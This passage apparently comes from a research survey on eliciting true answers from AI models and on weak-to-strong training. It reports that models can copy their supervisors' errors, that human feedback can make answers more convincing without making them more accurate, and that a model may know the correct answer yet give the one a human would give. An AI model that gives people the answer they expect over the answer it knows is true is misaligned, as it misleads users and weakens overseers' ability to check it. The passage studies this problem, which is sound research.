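The methods also had trouble when nearly all the training examples were of one kind, and when some questions had no objective answer. Neither training on easy problems with known answers nor combining several methods reliably fixed this. Most of these experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters that answered without writing out its reasoning, so newer systems may do better. The experiments still show that good results on standard tests, where truth is usually the most prominent pattern, may not carry over to less tidy data.

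Learners can also copy their teachers' errors. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the rate at which learners agreed with their teachers was often higher than the teachers' accuracy, which is only possible if the learners repeated some errors. Canavan and colleagues cite other work in which human feedback made models more convincing without making them more accurate.

The two views can both be right, since a model may know the correct answer and still give the one a human would give. The optimistic view has better support for tasks that people already do well, because the model has read many good answers. There is little evidence for either view on tasks beyond human ability. Christiano's argument that a better predictor of behavior may be only a better imitator applies more strongly as models get better at predicting people.

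Ordinary test questions are a poor way to tell whether a model has learned to give the true answer or the answer people usually give. Suppose the two agree on 95% of questions. A random sample of 20 verified questions will then contain on average only one where they differ, and has a 36% chance of containing none. A developer who can verify only a few answers should therefore choose questions that people usually get wrong.
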